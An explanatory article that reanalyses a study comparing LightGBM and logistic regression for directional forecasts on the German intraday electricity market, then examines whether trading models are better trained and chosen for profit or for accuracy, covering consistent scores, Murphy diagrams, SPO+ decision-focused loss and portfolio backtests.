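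Some of the study's results support this explanation. In the first two periods, accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, but dipped at one end of the curve for both models, while profit did not. Hornek and colleagues place the dip at "very high sample shares", but accuracy was already lower there, so they probably mean very high signal strengths. If so, the strongest signals were right less often but earned more per trade. This can happen only if those signals came before larger moves or were more often right on the large ones.

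The models' designs could make the effect stronger for logistic regression. Both models' inputs included the current offers and the average of the last four trades, which together indicate the gap between the current market price and the reference price. In logistic regression, the logarithm of the odds of a rise changes in proportion to each input, so a widening gap continues to strengthen the signal. LightGBM divides its inputs into ranges and treats all values within a range alike.

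In a simplified example, the gap is the only input and the logarithm of the odds is twice the gap in euros. Logistic regression then gives a 73% probability of a rise when the gap is €0.50 and 95% when it is €1.50. If LightGBM's highest dividing line is at €0.40, it gives both cases the same probability. Logistic regression's strongest signals would therefore have the widest gaps, while LightGBM's would include a mixture of wider and narrower ones. The real models are less tidy, partly because Hornek and colleagues scaled prices by each contract's past volatility, so the widest gap in the model is not always the widest in euros.

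If this mechanism explains the result, logistic regression's extra profit came largely from detecting that the reference price was out of date. A trader would not have earned that part of the profit.

### Could calibration explain the difference?

Ordinary overconfidence cannot explain the gap, because Hornek and colleagues compared equal shares of forecasts and overconfidence does not change their order. Calibration could still matter because the sample combines forecasts from 52 weekly versions of each model. Suppose LightGBM is right on 70% of its strong signals every week, but gives them a signal strength of 80% in calm weeks and 70% in volatile ones. The strongest signals in the combined sample would then come from calm weeks. If prices move by an average of €0.15 in calm weeks, those trades would earn €0.06 each, while equally accurate trades in volatile weeks, with an average move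 of €0.50, would earn €0.20. Logistic regression could then earn more just because its strong signals were spread more evenly over the year.

A bias towards one direction would have a similar effect. If a model's probabilities of a rise are all too high, its "up" signals look too strong and its "down" signals too weak, which changes the order of the combined list.

### Could anyone have earned these profits?

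Hornek and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could trade at the reference price. They chose it because it accounts for the size of price moves, and they left a realistic backtest to future work. The four-trade average is a good forecast. In their 2024 comparison, its root-mean-square error over the next five minutes was 1.5% lower than that of the latest trade price. An average of all trades in the previous 15 minutes did 45% worse than the latest price, so trades quickly became less useful for forecasting as they aged.

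The market can also change before an order arrives. Schaurecker and colleagues counted 240 million order submissions and changes on the German market in 2021, an average of 7.6 a second.

The directional study could have used a better entry price. *The Value of Battery Energy Storage in the Continuous Intraday Market* (Hornek, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also used the average of the last four trades as a forecast for contracts within five hours of delivery, but its simulated battery traded at the average price of the following minute. Using that price in the directional study would remove much of the gain from outdated trades, although it would still leave out the spread.

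Trading costs would probably eliminate the implied profits on the full sample. Hirsch and colleagues assumed an exchange fee of €0.09 per MWh. A trader who pays it on both the purchase and the sale pays €0.18, more than twice the largest implied profit. If average gains and losses were equal, a trader would need an accuracy of 87.5% in the first period, 81% in the middle one and 69% in the last to cover the fees alone. The strongest signals might do better if they came before much larger price moves.

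The bid-ask spread is a further cost for a trader who uses market orders. *An Empirical Analysis of the Bid-ask Spread in the Continuous Intraday Trading* (Balardy, 2022) found an average spread of €3 per MWh over the German trading session. That figure is too high for this study, because the paper's data are older and the spread narrows towards delivery. But even a spread of €0.10 per MWh would exceed the implied profit in every period.

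Hornek and colleagues conclude that the forecasts could generate profit in trading strategies. The evidence for this is weak for strategies that buy and sell repeatedly for a gain. The forecasts may be more useful to an energy supplier or battery owner who has to trade anyway and only wants to choose when, because that trader pays for one transaction with or without a forecast. Hornek's doctoral thesis, *Short-Term Electricity Price Forecasting for Flexibility Trading* (2025), uses directional forecasts to develop trading strategies for flexible equipment.

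### How strong is the evidence that one model earned more?

The first period contains about 524,000 forecasts, but consecutive ones share four of their five minutes, so there are only about 105,000 separate five-minute windows. That is plenty for measuring accuracy on the full sample, but the profit comparison depends on the strongest signals. The top 1% contains about 5,200 forecasts, or roughly 1,000 separate events if strong signals typically last for five minutes. With normally distributed moves of average size, the standard error of profit per trade would be about €0.01. It would be higher if strong signals came before larger moves or clustered on a few unusual days.

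When comparing inputs, Hornek and colleagues sensibly handled the overlap by calculating one error rate per contract in each period and applying a Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average difference between two series of forecast errors could be due to chance. They did not report a similar test of the two models' profits.

The researchers also chose the inputs for the final comparison by LightGBM's accuracy on the test period. This probably inflated the accuracy figures only slightly, because the two ways of summarising the order book gave results within half a percentage point of each other. But it may have favoured LightGBM over logistic regression, which might have done better with other inputs. They also repeatedly revised and evaluated the whole method over two years, so earlier results on some of the same data may have influenced the final version.

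### Analyses that would separate the explanations

The explanations can overlap, but they predict different results:

| Explanation | Analysis | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM overfitted | Compare both models' strongest signals on training and test data, then refit LightGBM with simpler trees | LightGBM's results fall much more on new data, and simpler trees raise its profit |
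| Logistic regression's strong signals came before larger moves | At equal coverage, split each model's profit into accuracy, average move and covariance | Its average move or covariance is higher |
| Calibration varied between weeks | Recalibrate each weekly model on earlier data and sort the forecasts again | The difference in profit shrinks |
| The reference price was outdated | Measure profit from quotes available after each forecast | Profits fall sharply, especially for logistic regression |
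| The middle period was more efficient | Compare profits after costs at those quotes across the three periods | The middle period still earns least |
| The difference was luck | Add up the difference in profit for each day and resample whole days | The confidence interval includes zero |

Another check on the reference price would be to test a simple rule that predicts a rise whenever the midpoint between the best bid and ask is above the average of the last four trades. If this rule came close to 58% accuracy in the first period, the models would have learned little beyond the fact that the reference price was out of date.

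Hornek and colleagues already have the trades and order-book data for all of these analyses. Splitting the profits is the easiest first step because it needs only the existing forecasts and price changes. It would show whether LightGBM's lower profit came from being wrong more often or from the size of the price moves.

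## Should models be trained and chosen for profit instead of accuracy?

Net profit is usually better for choosing between finished models than for training them. Profit is so noisy that a model trained directly on it may mostly fit chance results, while a steadier score such as squared error makes better use of limited data. Training on the trading decision can still help when a model is too simple for its market, because it can shift the model's unavoidable errors to cases where they lose little money.

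### When every sensible score gives the same ranking

A forecaster who has to give one number for tomorrow's return could report the average of the possible returns or their median. A score is consistent for the average if reporting the average gives the best expected score. Squared error has this property, and so do infinitely many other scores. Absolute error is consistent for the median.

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) shows that every score consistent for the average is a weighted combination of elementary scores, one for each threshold θ. The elementary score is |*r* − θ| if the forecast and the actual return *r* lie on opposite sides of θ, and zero otherwise. This is the regret of an investor who can pay θ for something that turns out to be worth *r*, and buys only if the forecast is above θ. Squared error gives every threshold the same weight.

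For a trader who goes long or short one unit without costs, only the threshold at zero matters. At that threshold, the score is the size of the move when the forecast direction is wrong and zero otherwise, so its average is half the gap between perfect-foresight profit and gross profit. The matching score for the median counts all wrong directions equally, so it ranks forecasts by directional accuracy.

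One forecast dominates another if it does at least as well on every consistent score. To check this, Ehm and colleagues plot each forecast's average elementary score against θ in what they call a Murphy diagram. A forecast dominates if its curve is never above the other's. Dominance can be rare. In an artificial example with ten forecasters and 21 events, they found it in only three of the 45 possible pairs.

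*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) proves that all scores consistent for the average rank two forecasts the same way if one forecaster has all the other's information, both use their information correctly, and neither model contains estimation error. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the score.

In an example adapted from one of Patton's, a price normally rises by €1.50 or falls by €0.50, with equal probability. On one day in ten, a crisis also lowers the price by €8.50. The "local" forecaster knows which normal move is coming but cannot predict crises. The "crisis" forecaster can predict only crises. Both forecast the average return correctly given what they know. The table shows their results over 20 typical days, alongside those of someone with both kinds of information.

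| | Local | Crisis | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 55% | 100% |
| Mean squared error | 6.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Gross profit, long or short every day | €20 | €25 | €34 |
| Net profit, buying only when the forecast exceeds a cost of €0.25 | €4.00 | €4.50 | €11.25 |
| Net profit, buying only when the forecast exceeds a cost of €0.60 | €0.50 | €0 | €8.10 |

The local forecaster is far more accurate but earns less when trading every day. For a trader who only buys, which of the two is better depends on the cost. The forecaster with both kinds of information is best in every row, as we would expect from Patton's result. Real trading models usually violate all three conditions, so we should expect some disagreement between scores.

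### What should the model learn to predict?

A researcher can train a model on the size of the return, on its direction, on direction weighted by the size of the move, or on profit itself. Suppose that after a certain pattern, a price rises by €1 with 70% probability and falls by €3 with 30% probability. With enough data, a flexible model would learn the following:

| Training target | What the model learns | Resulting trade |
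|---|---|---|
| Size of the return | An average return of −€0.20 | Sell |
| Direction | A 70% probability of a rise | Buy |
| Direction weighted by size | 44% of the expected movement is upward | Sell |
| Profit | Selling earns more | Sell |

Buying would be right 70% of the time and lose €0.20 on average. A model trained on utility, which also accounts for risk, would sell only a small amount, because the expected gain is small compared with the standard deviation of €1.83.

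Plain direction, which looks like the worst target here, has an advantage when data are scarce because a few extreme returns cannot dominate the training. Weighting 1,000 observations by the size of the move leaves roughly as much information as 640 equally weighted observations if returns are normally distributed, and about 400 if they follow the Student *t* distribution used earlier.

Evidence from share returns suggests that models trained on direction can predict it better than models trained on value. Quantpedia's *Is Machine Learning Better in Prediction of Direction or Value?* describes a study by Tingting Cheng, Yitong Shang and Albert Bo Zhao, who used 26 predictors to train similar models on either the direction or the value of returns. Logistic regression, trained on direction, was right about direction 54.91% of the time, compared with 52.08% for linear regression, trained on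 value. Random forests were right 61.31% of the time when trained on direction and 58.78% when trained on value.

Most of the improvement came from predicting falls. The lasso, a regression whose penalty removes less useful inputs, had an F-score for falls of 1.45 out of 100 when trained on value and 37.80 when trained on direction. The penalty probably shrank its value forecasts towards a positive average, making it behave much like the "always up" forecaster.

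The direction models also produced better investment results in nearly all the paired comparisons. However, the two kinds of model were used with different trading rules, so some of the gain may come from the rule instead of the training target. One direction strategy, for example, moved entirely into shares after an "up" forecast and entirely out after a "down" forecast.

### A Bitcoin model that became more accurate and earned less

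Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to classify Bitcoin's next day as bullish, bearish or "consolidation", meaning little change. The model used daily prices, trading volumes and technical indicators. They trained it first on labelled examples and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trained model was significantly more accurate than the untrained version, but its cumulative return in simulated trading was lower.

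Jang and colleagues blame the reward, which ignored risk and the size of price moves. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a price has a 40% chance of barely changing, a 35% chance of rising 5% and a 25% chance of falling 2%. "Consolidation" is most likely to earn the reward, but a trader who responds by staying in cash earns nothing. "Bullish" would be right less often, but buying would earn 1.25% on average.

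The experiment illustrates the problem well but is weaker evidence of its cause. It covers one asset, and a cumulative return depends heavily on how long the trader holds that asset. If Bitcoin rose during the test, an untrained model that called more days bullish could have earned more without any skill. Retraining the same model with a reward weighted by the size of the move would test the explanation more directly.

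### How "predict, then optimise" training works

Decision-focused training scores a forecast by the decision it leads to. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, developed a widely used version. They describe it in terms of costs, but for an investor choosing a portfolio it works like this:

1. The model predicts the return on each asset.
2. An optimiser chooses the portfolio that would be best if the predictions were correct.
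3. The researcher calculates what that portfolio actually earned.
4. The loss is the amount by which the best possible portfolio would have beaten it.

Suppose an investor can hold only one of two shares. The model predicts a return of 2% for share A and 1% for share B, so the investor buys A. If A actually returns 1% and B returns 4%, the investor has missed 3 percentage points of return by not choosing B, and this is the loss. Forecasts of −50% for A and −40% for B would have been far less accurate, but the investor would have bought B and the loss would have been zero.

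For a trader who goes long or short one unit, the loss is zero when the direction is right and twice the size of the move when it is wrong. The average loss is therefore the average perfect-foresight profit minus the average gross profit, so minimising it maximises gross profit. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that ordinary classification error is a special case where all moves are the same size.

A choice between two roads shows how fitting to the decision differs from fitting by squared error. The cost of each road depends on one input in a curved way, but the model can fit only straight lines. Lines fitted by squared error follow the costs closely but cross in the wrong place, so a driver who relies on them often takes the more expensive road. Lines fitted to the decision look nothing like the data, but they cross where the true costs cross, so the driver always chooses correctly on the training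 data.

This loss is difficult to minimise, because most small changes to a forecast leave the decision unchanged and a few change it abruptly. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore use a smoother substitute called SPO+, which is never smaller than the original loss. For the one-unit trader it works out as

SPO+ loss = 2 × max(0, |*r*| − 2 × sign(*r*) × forecast)

The loss falls steadily as the forecast moves in the right direction, and reaches zero once the forecast is at least half the actual move.

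Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, if the probabilities are fully known and outcomes are continuous and symmetric around their average, minimising SPO+ also minimises the original loss. This may not hold when returns are skewed. In the earlier pattern, with a 70% chance of a €1 rise and a 30% chance of a €3 fall, the forecast that minimises SPO+ is +€0.50. A trader following it would buy and lose €0.20 on average, whereas minimising squared error would lead to the profitable trade.

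### Does decision-focused training earn more?

Whether to train a model for profit instead of accuracy depends partly on whether it can represent the truth. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) prove in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* that, when data are plentiful, fitting the model first and optimising afterwards leads to better decisions than combining the two steps if the model can represent the truth, and worse decisions if it cannot. Financial models are almost always simplifications, which favours training for profit, but financial data are rarely plentiful.

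Tests on market data are inconclusive. In *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets*, Wang and Hasuike (2026) retrained models every month on American exchange-traded funds and charged all strategies a 0.5% trading fee. The table shows Sharpe ratios after fees.

| Training method | 2016–2024 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO+ | 0.79 | 1.13 | 2.12 |
| SPO+, with the fee in the optimiser | 0.72 | 2.17 | 0.75 |
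| Squared error | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| SPO+, with the fee and a penalty on concentrated portfolios | 0.55 | −0.05 | 1.16 |
| Neural network trained on return | 0.36 | −0.29 | 0.91 |
| Neural network trained on the Sharpe ratio | 0.17 | −0.21 | 0.76 |

SPO+ had a Sharpe ratio 0.13 higher than squared error over the full nine years, but that difference is small given that each ratio has a standard error of about 0.33. Including the actual fee in the optimiser lowered the overall ratio, although it should have helped. The version with the fee did much better than squared error in 2020 and much worse in 2024. The networks trained directly on return or the Sharpe ratio did worst overall, but the training target may not be the reason, because they also had a different structure from the linear models.

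Wang and Hasuike (2026), in *Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization*, report less favourable results for 2020 to 2026. These are the Sharpe ratios at the lowest level of risk aversion they tested:

| Method | Dow Jones shares | Broad funds | Sector and style funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO+ | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Squared error | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.38 |
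| Historical averages, no prediction model | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SPO+, moving 10% of the way to the new portfolio each month | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

SPO+ beat squared error in only one of the three groups, and simple historical averages beat both in all three. Both trained models had monthly turnover above 80%, which costs at least 5% a year at a fee of 0.5%. SPO+ also produced forecasts far larger than realistic monthly returns, so the optimiser gives fees too little weight. It will make a trade with a predicted advantage of 30% despite a 0.5% fee, even if the true advantage is 0.3%.

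When the strategy moved only a tenth of the way towards each new portfolio, turnover fell below 10% and the Sharpe ratios improved greatly. But Wang and Hasuike did not apply this rule to the squared-error forecasts. The strategy also started with equal amounts in every asset and moved away from that split slowly, so diversification and lower fees may explain much of the improvement.

Another approach is to adjust a model's probabilities after training. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (Wright, 2026) gives more weight to calibration errors that would have a larger effect on the trading decision after costs and position limits. In a test on share-index futures, this reduced the loss from poor decisions by over 30% compared with uncalibrated forecasts. It also reduced how often trades hit position or trading limits, from 16.0%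 of cases to 5.1%.

The Sharpe ratio improved from −3.62 to −2.29 during a period of losses, so an investor would still have done better holding cash. This is good evidence that overconfident forecasts can be expensive, but it doesn't show that the method can make a losing strategy profitable.

### Which forecast errors cost a risk-averse investor most?

Squared error treats a one-point mistake the same way for every asset. An investor who balances return against risk would take a larger position in a calm asset than in a volatile one with the same expected return, so a mistake about the calm asset costs more. If the forecast errors for several assets form a vector *e*, Σ is the covariance matrix of returns and γ measures the investor's dislike of risk, the standard calculation gives

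loss of utility = *e*ᵀΣ⁻¹*e* / (2γ)

For a single asset, this loss is the squared error divided by 2γσ², where σ² is the variance. The loss from a one-point error is therefore 16 times as large when the asset's standard deviation is 5% as when it is 20%.

The damage from forecast errors also depends on the correlation between assets. Suppose two assets are equally volatile and have a correlation of 0.9. Overestimating both returns by one point does relatively little damage, because the investor takes somewhat too much of a risk the assets share. Overestimating one by a point and underestimating the other by a point produces the same squared error but a loss 19 times as large, because the investor makes a large bet on the difference between their returns.

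In the *Journal of Forecasting*, Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke derive a risk-adjusted error measure for several assets and show that root-mean-square error is a special case of it under quite restrictive assumptions.

Decision-focused training can produce a similar weighting. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) describes earlier work in which this training weighted errors by the inverse covariance matrix. In that work, the weighting created deliberate biases that improved portfolios even though prediction errors were larger. A risk-adjusted error measure offers some of the same benefit and is easier to minimise, but it requires a good estimate of the covariance matrix.

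### Why training on profit can backfire

Even if profit is the right goal, a model trained to minimise another score may earn more. Patton points out that training on the score that matters is not always best in finite samples, because a slightly biased method with less estimation error can do better. Profit is usually a noisy score, and it gives little guidance during training because a small change to a forecast usually leaves the trade unchanged.

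A model trained on profit is also fitted to the trading rule and costs its designer assumed. In the example with the local and crisis forecasters, raising the cost from €0.25 to €0.60 reversed their ranking. A good forecast of the average return would still be useful after such a change, but a model trained for one fee might have to be retrained for another.

Training for profit can also favor strategies whose risks do not show up in the training data. Suppose a strategy gains €1 on most days but has a 1-in-250 chance each day of losing €300. It loses about €0.20 a day on average. But a 250-day training period has a 37% chance of containing no large loss, in which case the strategy would show a €250 profit. Training on the Sharpe ratio would make the strategy look even better, because its measured volatility would be zero.

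Ordinary market risk can cause the same confusion. In a rising market, a model trained on profit may simply learn to hold shares. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested trading systems built on large language models and found that no run had a significant alpha, the part of the return that market exposure does not explain. It recommends reporting alpha and market exposure alongside every return.

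### Fitting for accuracy and choosing by profit

One compromise is to divide the data into three consecutive periods. The researcher fits the models on the earliest period with a stable score, such as squared error for returns or the Brier score for probabilities, then uses net profit on the next period to choose the model, the cut-off and the position sizes. The researcher uses the final period only once, to estimate profit after costs, with a confidence interval.

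Wright's study uses a version of this procedure called nested walk-forward testing, which repeats it over successive periods. Wright fixed the analysis plan in advance and left gaps between periods to keep later information out of the training data.

Separating forecasting from trading also makes it easier to see where an improvement comes from. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), a study of automated trading in prediction markets, kept the forecasts the same and changed only the choice of trades, their size and the limits on risk. These changes improved the results considerably, though the study calls its evidence preliminary because the sample was modest. A trader might therefore gain more from improving the trading rule than from retraining the forecasting model.

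If a model is clearly too simple, the researcher can add some decision-focused training without relying on it entirely. *The intersection of machine learning with forecasting and optimisation* (2022) describes a "warm start", which trains first on squared error and then on regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest minimising a mixture of squared error and their decision loss, which would discourage absurd forecasts. The researcher should use either method only if it beats the original model on later data.

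The uncertainty in that comparison matters as much as the average. If one model earns €0.01 more per trade than another and the standard error of the difference is €0.02, that difference gives little reason to prefer it. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* found that one run of each model over a year was too little data to tell most of them apart.

Trading costs are uncertain too, so it helps to compare models over a range of them. A Murphy diagram shows whether one model is better at every threshold a trader is likely to face. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (Barendse and Patton, 2021) provides a formal test for comparing forecasts across a whole family of scores, which avoids picking a score that happens to favour one model.
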